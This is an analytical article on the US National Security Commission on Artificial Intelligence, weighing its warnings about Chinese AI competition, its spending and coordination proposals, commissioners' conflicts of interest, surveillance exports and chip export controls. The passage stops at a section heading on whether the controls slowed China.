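# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and its account of US–China AI competition

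## The commission and its warning that China could take the lead in AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a 15-member advisory body that the US Congress created in August 2018 to study what artificial intelligence meant for American security. It began work in March 2019 and closed in October 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. The commission is best known for warning that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade.

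Congress created the commission in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The act required the members to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defence. Ethics was one of nine subjects listed in the mandate, but the main question was how to advance the technology, which assumes that the country should. According to NSCAI's list of members, six congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Mac Thornberry, a Republican committee chairman, nominated Schmidt, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, nominated Work.

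The commissioners sent Congress an interim report in November 2019 and approved their 756-page final report in March 2021. Both were concerned with a goal China's government had set in its 2017 national AI development plan, which was to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commissioners acknowledged in the NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) that many countries had national AI plans. China's worried them because they read the 2030 goal as part of a broader strategy to challenge America's military and economic position, in Asia and beyond, and because they thought China might have the means to reach it.

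### Why a Chinese lead would matter

The commission's argument starts from the kind of technology AI is. The commissioners accepted that AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, but found the label too narrow. Facial recognition software, for example, tags friends in photographs on social media, and a government can use it to track a minority. In 2019 they preferred to call AI a general-purpose technology, one with uses nearly everywhere. By 2021 they went further, writing in the executive summary of the NSCAI's *Final Report* that AI was "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, though they then used Thomas Edison's description of electricity to explain what AI was like.

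A machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster than a person gives its owner an edge in any field, so a country that leads in commercial AI could also gain a military lead. During the Cold War, defence research produced technologies such as stealth and satellite navigation a generation before the market had them. With AI, the Pentagon mostly adapts what companies have already built. NSCAI reasoned that if the best companies were Chinese, American forces would have to use inferior systems or buy better ones from China or elsewhere.

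The weakest step in the commission's argument is its claim that an early lead lasts. In the final report's summary, the commissioners asserted that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", but they did not elaborate. Sixteen months earlier they had given several reasons to doubt this: the algorithms behind AI applications were public, development tools were spreading at an accelerating pace, and extra data would bring diminishing returns. All of these help whoever is behind. A leader may still pull away, for instance by attracting the best researchers or by using AI to speed up AI research, but anyone who claims that an early lead lasts has to show that these effects outweigh the ones that help followers.

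The commissioners cited figures to support their view that China could catch up. China's total spending on research and development had grown 30-fold between 1991 and 2015, and forecasters expected it to pass US spending in absolute terms within ten years. One study that NSCAI cited projected that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10% of papers in 2020 and in the most-cited 1% by 2025. Beijing had also formed a "national team" of technology firms, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime, which supported national laboratories in fields such as deep learning. It was recruiting AI researchers abroad and trying to bring Chinese researchers home.

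These measures are indirect. The spending figure covers research of every kind, and a thirtyfold rise over 24 years is much easier from a low base. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, so a country can do very well on them without building the best systems. The United States was far ahead on other measures in the same report. It had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as its nearest competitor, and around 80% of the foreign students who took computer science doctorates there stayed on afterwards. The commissioners also thought that people overrated China's advantage in data, since extensive data on Chinese shoppers may be of little use for other purposes. The 2019 evidence supports concern about the trend but falls far short of showing that China had drawn level.

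By 2021 the worry had become a forecast. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the final report, the commissioners wrote that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but that "the gap is closing quickly" and China stood "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021), they called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The executive summary makes the forecast conditional, stating that China could surpass the United States "if current trends do not change". China's failure to overtake the United States would therefore count against the forecast only if those trends had continued.

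The commissioners most wanted to change the trends in Washington. For fiscal year 2020 the government had requested $973 million for AI research outside defence, and its request for the core of that research was up by less than 2%. Over five years federal money for computer science had grown by 12.7%, while the number of tenure-track posts in the field had grown by 118%. The National Science Foundation, which pays for most academic computer science in the United States, would have needed to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the best-qualified proposals it had received. No one was in charge of technology policy as a whole. The White House divided it among separate councils and offices for security, science, the economy, domestic policy and the budget, and the president or vice president had to settle their disagreements.

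### The council, the strategy and the $32 billion

The commissioners proposed a new Technology Competitiveness Council and drafted the executive order to create it. Under the draft in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*, the vice president would chair the council. Its members would include the secretaries of state, defence, the treasury, commerce, energy and homeland security, along with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House budget director. A new assistant to the president would run it from day to day. Within a year, and every year after that, the council would give the president a National Technology Strategy that assessed how American industries compared with their rivals, listed the most important sectors, and made recommendations on research, talent and the protection of technology. It would also work with the budget office to bring agencies' spending into line with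 the strategy, which would probably have been its most important power. The commissioners added that they did not want a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

The commissioners wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 33 times the 2020 request. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the whole package on the day of its release in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describing it as the start of an overdue national strategy for technology.

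Five years later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy does the coordinating work. It was one of the existing bodies that the commissioners had considered necessary but insufficient. The House Science Committee (2026) explained in a hearing paper that a 2020 law gave the office the job of coordinating federal AI research. The office also coordinated the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The vice president's council did not take over either task.

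The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to the strategy the commissioners wanted. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. But it is a plan for AI, and the commissioners wanted a yearly strategy for all the important emerging technologies. Calls for a strategy also continued after the plan was published. At a January 2026 hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had co-led a House task force on AI, urged Congress and the executive branch to craft a "unified and effective national AI strategy".

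The $32 billion was still a request in 2024, when a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer included the same figure in a roadmap for AI legislation. Amba Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that spending on this scale could give even more power to the companies that own AI infrastructure, since a few large firms sell the computing power that academic researchers need.

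### Commissioners with a stake in the answer

Some of those firms had people on the commission. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy was chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. With Schmidt, they held five of the fifteen seats. In an interview, Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman denied that the commission was independent and described its members as basically current and former chief executives and senior managers of big technology companies. Her description is overstated, since the other members included a university president, a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a former telecommunications regulator and two former Pentagon officials. But her objection still has force because the industry held a third of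 the seats.

Schmidt drew most of the criticism. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) argued that the commission's recommendations could steer public funds to Schmidt and his business partners, who had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. It had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt still chaired the commission. Warren took these cases from press reports and asked the defence secretary ten questions, but she did not claim to have proved that Schmidt broke the law. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, complained instead that Schmidt pursued personal and business connections with China's AI industry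 while warning American policymakers about it.

Schmidt had, however, disclosed at least one of the disputed investments, in a logistics company called Beacon, to the government, as Warren acknowledged. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, including chapter 11, on AI innovation at home, where the $32 billion belongs. Schmidt said the recommendations distilled the views of "hundreds and hundreds of experts". Much of the world's knowledge of AI was also inside these companies, and a commission without them would have understood the technology less well.

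The conflict of interest is a stronger reason to doubt the commission's recommendations than its warning about China. Anyone could check the citation counts and research budgets, but how many billions the government should spend on AI is a matter of judgement, and several commissioners or their employers stood to gain from higher spending.

Outsiders could not easily judge any of this at first, because the commission held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, asked for access and records, and in September 2019 it sued under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records that an agency already holds, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings and let the public in.

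EPIC won on both. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the first law. He compared the government's invitation not to read the statute literally to a stranger offering candy to a child (EPIC, 2019). The government then argued that if the commission was an agency under one law, it could not also be an advisory committee under the other. McFadden disagreed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to look back by handing over old records and forward by opening its future meetings.

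The commission scheduled its first public full meeting for 20 July 2020, as EPIC (2020) announced, and settled its records dispute with EPIC a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The commissioners therefore wrote the whole interim report, including its reading of China, in private, but approved the final report in public. EPIC complained in *Playing Both Sides* that it had received none of Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure form, which was far longer than his colleagues' forms.

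### The forecast in late 2026

The commission's forecast covers the decade ending in 2031. A little over halfway through, the United States leads in AI models. The strongest publicly released models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. CNAS has also written that the United States is commonly seen as still ahead at the frontier.

China, however, leads in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the top open-weight model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December 2026. American companies have kept their overall lead since 2021, which is some evidence that first movers gain a lasting advantage, but a lead of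 months over rivals who give their models away is only weak support for that claim.

The gap looks much wider in computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and a country can make up for small data centres by building many of them. But China would struggle to do that quickly, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

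None of this refutes the commissioners, because they predicted only what could happen if trends continued, and some things did change, including American controls on chip exports. But their own recommendations can't explain much of the US lead. The United States stayed ahead without the vice president's council they recommended, and senators were still asking for the research money in 2024. Either the commissioners overestimated how much the lead depended on federal organization and research budgets, or private companies made up for what the government failed to do. The second seems more likely, because NSCAI had already found in 2019 that companies spent far more on AI than the government did.

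Leading in the adoption of AI is different from leading in its development, and the commissioners did not consistently distinguish the two. In 2021 they wrote about the "leading center of AI innovation", which suggests laboratories and models. In 2019 they had also feared that the United States would lose its place as the main base for applying AI, and had judged Chinese firms "poised to become leaders in applied AI" in areas such as health care, education and online commerce. A country whose models are six months behind the best can still be first to put them into most of its hospitals and factories, and free, downloadable models make that cheaper. Rankings of models and estimates of data-centre capacity don't show which country leads in adoption. The commissioners also faulted their own government in this area, concluding in 2019 that the United States was failing to turn its broad strengths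 in AI into specific advantages for national security.

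## Military-civil fusion and AI-enabled repression

The commissioners worried most about the use of AI by China's army and police. In the ninth chapter of the final report, NSCAI listed China's commercial strengths: advances in facial recognition and language processing, social media and shopping companies with users around the world, 5G networks abroad, and many respected papers. The commissioners wrote that these strengths matter for national security only because China's government is a "single-party authoritarian regime" and a threat to American interests.

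Much of the case rests on that exception, and the commissioners did not separate its two parts. One-party rule alone can't justify the case, since many authoritarian governments pose no threat to the United States. Some of the argument also doesn't depend on it. The fear of relying on foreign systems would apply to any country that took the lead, although relying on an ally is less dangerous. Authoritarian rule adds the concerns that the government can, as NSCAI put it in 2019, "compel ostensibly private companies to act on their behalf", and that it uses AI to control its own population. The evidence for these two concerns is uneven.

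### How fusion is meant to work

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing on civilian firms, universities and research for military purposes, and the reverse. The United States has a similar-sounding approach, civil-military integration, in which government and commercial facilities cooperate on research, manufacturing and maintenance. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, written by Stone and Wood for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, argues that fusion goes far deeper because the state directs it and intends to use every form of state and commercial power.

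Fusion can save the army time and money by letting it buy or adapt products that companies build for ordinary customers, instead of developing everything itself. Defense One (2025) described a company called JOUAV, which sells drones that take off vertically and AI software that combines data from thermal sensors. A fishing crew with no military training could use these products to spot ships at night, well beyond the horizon, and so do the work of a naval scout. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, explained that Beijing has focused the policy on new fields such as AI, robotics, space and the deep sea, where the United States has no assured advantage.

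The NSCAI commissioners thought military-civil fusion was making progress. They wrote in 2019 that China was using a growing number of companies to advance the aims of the party and the army, and was eroding the distinction between civilian and military AI research. They gave no figures for how much civilian AI reached the army. Their endnote cites earlier testimony by Kania and an article by Lorand Laskai for the Council on Foreign Relations.

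The commissioners also reported that Chinese researchers were working on drone swarms, information operations and software to support commanders' decisions, and that the army had made "intelligentization", a shift to warfare built around AI, a goal of its modernization. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated two months before the adopted text, they wrote that China hoped to offset American superiority in conventional forces by "leapfrogging" to a new generation of technology. It was investing in swarming drones to contest US naval supremacy and testing algorithms in war games. Most of this concerns research and intentions, which are easier to observe from outside than working weapons.

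### Evidence from the army's contracts

Some analysts were already more cautious. Three months before the interim report, CNAS (2019) argued that fusion deserved serious scrutiny but that it was "equally important to recognize the inefficiencies and weaknesses exhibited to date".

The best evidence since then comes from the purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), collected by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 published procurement records, and sorted the purchases into seven areas. The PLA bought command-and-control systems and automated targeting software least often, and most of these systems seemed designed to help people make decisions rather than to replace them. The most promising uses were back-office jobs such as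 intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, identified 1,560 organizations that won contracts in 2,857 AI-related award notices the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They sorted the 338 that had won at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are mostly small companies founded after 2010 that report no state ownership. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions. Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 but won only 764 contracts, about three each. State-owned conglomerates and their institutes also dominated by value, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army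 to rival the US*.

The old defence industry therefore still led, years after Beijing had made fusion a national strategy. The figures may understate the role of newcomers, though, because the researchers did not classify the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract, which would include small firms making their first sale to the army. Defense One reported the army's growing use of nontraditional vendors as a key finding, but two years of notices is a short period for judging a trend, and public notices omit secret purchases.

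In 2026 three CSET researchers analysed thousands of the PLA's procurement requests. They found interest in drone swarms, deepfake tools and autonomous decision-making systems, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. They also judged that the United States kept its advantages in computing power and operational experience. A request is weaker evidence than a contract, because an army can ask for things no supplier can yet deliver.

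None of these numbers measures fusion directly. American contractors also sell to their own military, including Rebellion Defense, which Schmidt's firm had backed. Showing that fusion is more than ordinary contracting would require evidence of compulsion, such as a company that wanted to refuse the army and couldn't. Contract notices can't provide that evidence. The commissioners were right that private Chinese firms sell AI to the army, but the claim that the line between civilian and military research is disappearing is much less certain, though Washington has tied visa rules to it.

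The commissioners knew that their programme might be compared to China's military-civil fusion. They wrote in 2021 that they were not calling for Chinese-style fusion, and in the same passage urged a "government-led process" to rebalance the roles of government, industry and academia. In the January draft they had insisted that American technology firms "are not instruments of state power", and a paragraph later proposed "a hybrid approach meshing government and private sector efforts". The two systems still differ, because an American company can refuse to work with the government. The commissioners had reported in 2019 that some technology workers wanted their employers to limit or avoid work for the Pentagon. Conflicts with AI companies such as Anthropic are evidence that companies are free to refuse, though according to The Decoder, the CSET researchers count these conflicts among the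 things that now weaken the American position.

### Surveillance in China and for export

The commissioners had firmer evidence on repression. In 2019 they wrote that China was using AI to build "a dystopian surveillance state" and facial recognition to identify and repress minorities. On Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, they cited Human Rights Watch, which had documented the compulsory mass collection of voice samples and DNA and the use of AI to profile and track everyone in the region. Scharre (2023), of CNAS, later gave the congressional commission on China a list of police tools, including software that tracks people's movements through their cars, phones, petrol purchases, electricity use and parcel deliveries, and facial recognition that deliberately targets Uyghurs. Scharre said that Xinjiang was the most extreme case but that police used many of the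 same tools nationwide.

State surveillance and China's image-recognition companies also strengthened each other. *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019) is a set of slides that an unnamed briefer presented to NSCAI in May 2019 and that came to light through EPIC's lawsuit. It gives the briefer's views, not the commission's. According to the slides, the surveillance boom made the government both an anchor customer for these companies and their largest source of data. Four of them, SenseTime, Yitu, Face++ and Cloudwalk, were together worth almost $11 billion. Once they were operating at scale, they expanded into other products, such as face recognition for office buildings, and into other countries.

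By 2021 the commission was paying more attention to China's exports of surveillance technology. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the fifteenth chapter of its final report, said that Chinese firms had provided surveillance and smart-city technology to hundreds of cities, particularly in developing countries. The commission feared that authoritarian governments would use the technology to tighten control and that some elected governments would be tempted to do the same. It also feared that Beijing would gain leverage over countries that depended on Chinese equipment.

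The commissioners had also admitted in 2019 that at least 74 countries besides China were using AI surveillance, including many liberal democracies. That complicates this argument, because buying the equipment doesn't make a government authoritarian. The effects depend heavily on what courts and legislatures let the police do with it. So although the number of cities with Chinese systems is good evidence of sales, it does little to show that repression followed.

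### The social credit briefing

Social credit is probably the best-known example of Chinese digital control, and the commission's treatment of it departed from what the May 2019 briefer had told it. The briefer said that the usual Western account "does not reflect the situation on the ground". In that account, each citizen gets a three-digit score based on what they buy, where they go and whom they know, and the score decides where they work and whether they can take a train. The briefer thought that Western coverage had confused two separate things.

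One was a national blacklist, kept by China's Supreme People's Court, of people who have failed to follow a court order, for instance by not paying a debt or a fine. Officials decide who goes on the list, without using a score or an algorithm. People on it can't buy property or serve as company directors, and they face restrictions on train and air travel. The briefer compared this with New York State's power to suspend the driving licence of someone who owes more than $10,000 in taxes.

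The other was Sesame Credit, a score that Alibaba calculated from customers' payments and purchases on its own platform. It worked much like a loyalty scheme. A good score let customers hire a bicycle without a deposit, and a low one had no consequences. Alibaba had failed to get a licence for an official credit-rating company, so traditional banks couldn't use the scores for loans. Some local governments were testing ratings of citizens, but the briefer called these "inconsequential pilot programs".

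Six months later, in the interim report, the commissioners wrote that China aspired to create social credit systems that would blacklist people based on whom they communicated with, where they travelled, what they bought and how they used their phones. This is very close to the account the briefer had rejected. Even more oddly, the four pieces cited in the endnote include Jamie Horsley's "China's Orwellian Social Credit Score Isn't Real" and Louise Matsakis's "How the West Got China's Social Credit System Wrong".

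In the commissioners' defence, they wrote "aspires", and the briefer was describing the situation in 2019. The briefer also listed five steps by which social credit could become draconian. Beijing could extend the local pilots nationwide, attach real penalties to bad scores, merge government and company data, let algorithms make the decisions, and finally score people on their predicted behaviour. Merging the data would be easy because people already had to give their real name and national identity number to get a phone number or use online services, so every database contained the same identifier. The commissioners could have based a careful warning on this, but they gave none of the reasoning, and anyone who skipped the endnotes would have come away with the version that two of the cited articles were written to correct.

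The official summaries of the final report's chapters on competition, civil liberties and the international order don't mention social credit. In 2023 Scharre described it as "a series of different databases, scores, and blacklists". This is much closer to the briefer's description, although Scharre thought the purpose was social and political control, while the briefer had stressed fraud and unpaid debts. The error doesn't affect the evidence on Xinjiang, but it suggests that the commissioners accepted an alarming claim about China too readily when it fitted the rest of their account.

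More recent warnings are about prediction. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), a foundation that Congress funds, reviewed four technologies that could strengthen Beijing's control, including AI surveillance through "city brains", systems that combine a city's data. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), the Democratic members warned of "pre-emptive repression", the last of the briefer's five steps, in which AI would detect dissent before anyone expressed it. Both bodies were mostly describing where the technology could lead, and both exist partly to warn of such dangers, so their accounts are better guides to the danger than to what Chinese police can do today.

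CNAS (2026) assessed the capabilities, design choices and security flaws of AI models from seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It concluded that wide adoption would give the Communist Party leverage and embed its ideology in foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This extends the commission's argument about exports to AI models, and China's lead in open-weight models makes it more pressing. But Beijing has much less hold over the users of an open-weight model, who can retrain it themselves, than over a city whose cameras a Chinese company maintains.

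### A coalition of democracies

The commissioners wanted democracies to compete with China's surveillance exports by offering better alternatives. An early version of the plan, in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, was called the "Coalition of Coalitions" and relied on several international efforts. The final report proposed a single Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries. Its members would coordinate on technical standards, joint research, human rights, data-sharing, talent and the protection of technology. They would also launch an International Digital Democracy Initiative to align their foreign aid so that other countries could afford digital systems that respect privacy and rights.

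The main difficulty was paying for alternatives to Chinese technology. The commissioners cited a forecast that the world would need $8.9 trillion of telecommunications infrastructure over about 20 years and would fall $1 trillion short on current trends. A government with no affordable alternative will buy the Chinese system whatever Washington thinks of it. It cost less to work on technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. The countries that write them can favour their own companies' designs or build in privacy protections. The commissioners asked for a national plan to shape these standards and for clearer leadership on technology in the State Department, where allies often didn't know which official to call.

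A coalition like this would also need its leader to set an example. *Upholding Democratic Values*, the eighth chapter of NSCAI's final report, recommended more openness about how federal agencies use AI, testing for privacy and fairness, stronger oversight, and a way for people to challenge decisions, since any system will sometimes flag the wrong person. The commissioners declined to "draw all of the lines" on what agencies may do, though they thought facial recognition might be outpacing the rules for its use. In *The Government is Racing to Deploy AI*, Toomey (2021) objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the government was rushing to deploy AI while its plans for protecting civil liberties had "barely taken shape".

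There was also friction with allies over privacy. EPIC's *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment* points out that the commissioners called the European Union's main privacy law "a significant obstacle" to standardizing privacy rules. Any coalition of democracies would need the EU, and that law is a large part of the EU's own response to surveillance.

The United States has built parts of what the commissioners proposed. In testimony published as the German Marshall Fund's *National Security Challenges*, a former White House official described carrying out technology strategy through the US–EU Trade and Technology Council and a working group of the Quad, which joins the United States with Australia, India and Japan. President Biden held the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021. Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy institute, cited the commission's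 final report in arguing for a pro-democracy technology alliance. At home, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which has no legal force, states that people "should be free from unchecked surveillance" and that agencies and companies should assess surveillance tools for harm before using them. The council and the working group are far narrower than the coalition the commissioners had in mind, and most of the developing countries whose cities buy Chinese systems belong to neither.

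## Keeping chips, companies and research out of China's reach

The commissioners also believed that China was building its AI industry partly on American technology. *Technology Protection*, the fourteenth chapter of NSCAI's final report, describes a "campaign of licit and illicit technology transfer" and states that Chinese theft cost the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. The commissioners counted espionage and the evasion of export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, as theft. They also included commercial deals that give Chinese firms access to American intellectual property, though many such deals are legal.

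### Where the $600 billion came from

The commissioners' source for the figure was a newspaper article that quoted William Evanina, then the head of US counterintelligence. The Independent reported the same estimate in February 2020, along with the FBI's count of about 1,000 investigations into attempted Chinese theft of American technology. Evanina later repeated the range in testimony to Congress and stressed that it covered only losses to China.

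The top of the range appears to come from a private group, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. The IP Commission (2017) put annual losses from theft by all countries, not just China, at between $225 billion and $600 billion. It added up $29 billion for counterfeit and pirated goods, $18 billion for pirated software, and $180 billion to $540 billion for trade secrets. Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and over nine-tenths of the high one.

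The estimate that trade-secret theft costs advanced economies 1% to 3% of GDP came from a 2014 study by CREATe.org, a group that works against piracy and corruption, and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. As Passman (2014) explained to a Senate committee on CREATe's behalf, the study based the range on data about other illicit activity, such as fraud, corruption and black markets, rather than a count of stolen secrets. Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Trade Secrets*, objected that these activities have nothing apparent in common with trade-secret theft except that they are illegal. The study listed eight of them and relied on the four that fell between 1% and 3%. All American research and development costs only about 2.5% of GDP, so the estimate implies, implausibly, that thieves take more secrets in a year than companies create.

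Ciuriak and Ptashkina estimate that the theft of American intellectual property causes losses of about $2 billion a year. They took the share of stock that American shops lose, mostly to theft, and applied it to what foreigners pay to use American intellectual property. The result is a guess, and probably too low for China, which buys few licences for the technology it uses. The US International Trade Commission produced a better figure in 2010, when it put losses to China alone at $48.2 billion, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019) notes that the range is so wide because many firms couldn't calculate their losses. About three-quarters of the total was lost sales.

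The theft is real, but almost no evidence supports the $600 billion figure. None of these estimates isolates AI, and the IP Commission's three categories leave out the legal deals that NSCAI included in its definition.

### Machines instead of algorithms

The commissioners recommended "targeted disentanglement", which meant cutting selected technology ties with China and keeping the rest. They didn't try to control algorithms, because these were already widely available and in commercial use. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the machines that produce the best ones.

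The most important of these machines do lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print the finest lines because their light has a very short wavelength. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines use a laser with a longer wavelength and focus it through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image. According to NSCAI, only EUV can mass-produce chips of the "5-nanometre" generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer generations). ArF immersion is the only other method that works at 28 nanometres or below, and the best immersion machines work below 16.

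The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Other big suppliers of chipmaking equipment include Nikon and Canon in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. China imported more of this equipment than any other country but had none of the largest or most advanced manufacturers.

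Washington had already learned that it couldn't block China's access to chipmaking equipment alone. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), from Congress's audit office, found that China had cut its lag in chip manufacturing from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for such controls, had done nothing to stop China from buying equipment, because no member other than the United States was concerned about the purchases. The commissioners therefore wanted an agreement among only the American, Dutch and Japanese governments. Each would adopt "presumptive denial" for EUV and ArF immersion machines, refusing a licence for China unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The policy would also cover components such as mirrors and light sources, so that Chinese factories would struggle to repair the machines they already had.

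Part of this was already in place, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, had let ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China lapse in 2019. Ball (2025) told a House committee that this is now widely seen as the most important obstacle to China's making leading-edge chips. But ASML could still sell immersion machines to China, and van Gerven noted at the time, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, that the commission was asking for a significant extension of the restrictions.

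The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Robert Work, its vice chair, thought the country already had such a lead but depended on factories in Taiwan for it. If China absorbed the island, Work said in remarks posted by WestExec, the United States might end up two generations behind. The commissioners therefore also asked Congress for a 40% tax credit for chip factories and at least $15 billion in subsidies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021). The new American factories would also buy equipment, which would partly make up for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' lost sales to China.

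The commissioners were much more cautious about controlling the chips themselves. They warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably do "substantial damage" to the American chip industry and could make the United States less competitive overall. For the most powerful AI chips, they proposed only that American firms selling to China certify that the buyer wouldn't use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to the Commerce Department every quarter. They had evidence that American chips were in a supercomputer used for surveillance in Xinjiang. They admitted that the rule wouldn't stop a determined adversary, but thought it would deter American companies from knowingly helping one.

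### From two generations to "as large of a lead as possible"

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022. It provided about $39 billion for chip factories, well over twice the commission's minimum, and a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

The controls that followed went much further than the commission had advised. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, rejected the old policy of staying only "a couple of generations" ahead. In key technologies such as advanced chips, the Biden administration would seek "as large of a lead as possible". This was a major change because officials no longer had a target lead at which they could stop adding controls.

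Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, described these as "targeted" updates in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The law firm Gibson Dunn called them "an effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).

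Both descriptions fit parts of the rules. The equipment rules resembled the commission's plan. They applied to factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and set a presumption of denial for licences only where the factory's owner was Chinese. The rules on AI chips required a licence instead of the commission's certificates and quarterly reports. Americans also needed a licence to help the factories covered by the equipment rules, even if they sold them nothing.

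The commissioners had drafted a three-part test for new controls. Each control should target a choke point, have a clear objective that accounts for how soon China could build its own alternative, and have the agreement of any ally that makes the same technology. The October rules did not at first meet the third condition, because the United States had consulted its allies but acted before they did. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, and the Dutch extended theirs to older immersion machines in 2024.

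Even then there was no general presumption of denial. In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that some choke-point equipment was still on sale to most of China, and called for country-wide bans. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, recommended a country-wide presumption of denial for lithography machines and limits on ASML's servicing of the immersion machines already in China. NSCAI had asked for almost the same things five years earlier. Washington had thus gone further on chips than NSCAI, which had urged restraint there, but the allies had still not fully carried out NSCAI's main proposal on equipment.

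Policy on chips then became less predictable. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. That summer it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The new policy is closer to the commission's position than the 2022 rules were, though the commissioners had wanted to protect human rights and never suggested that the government take a share of the sales.

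### Whether the controls slowed China

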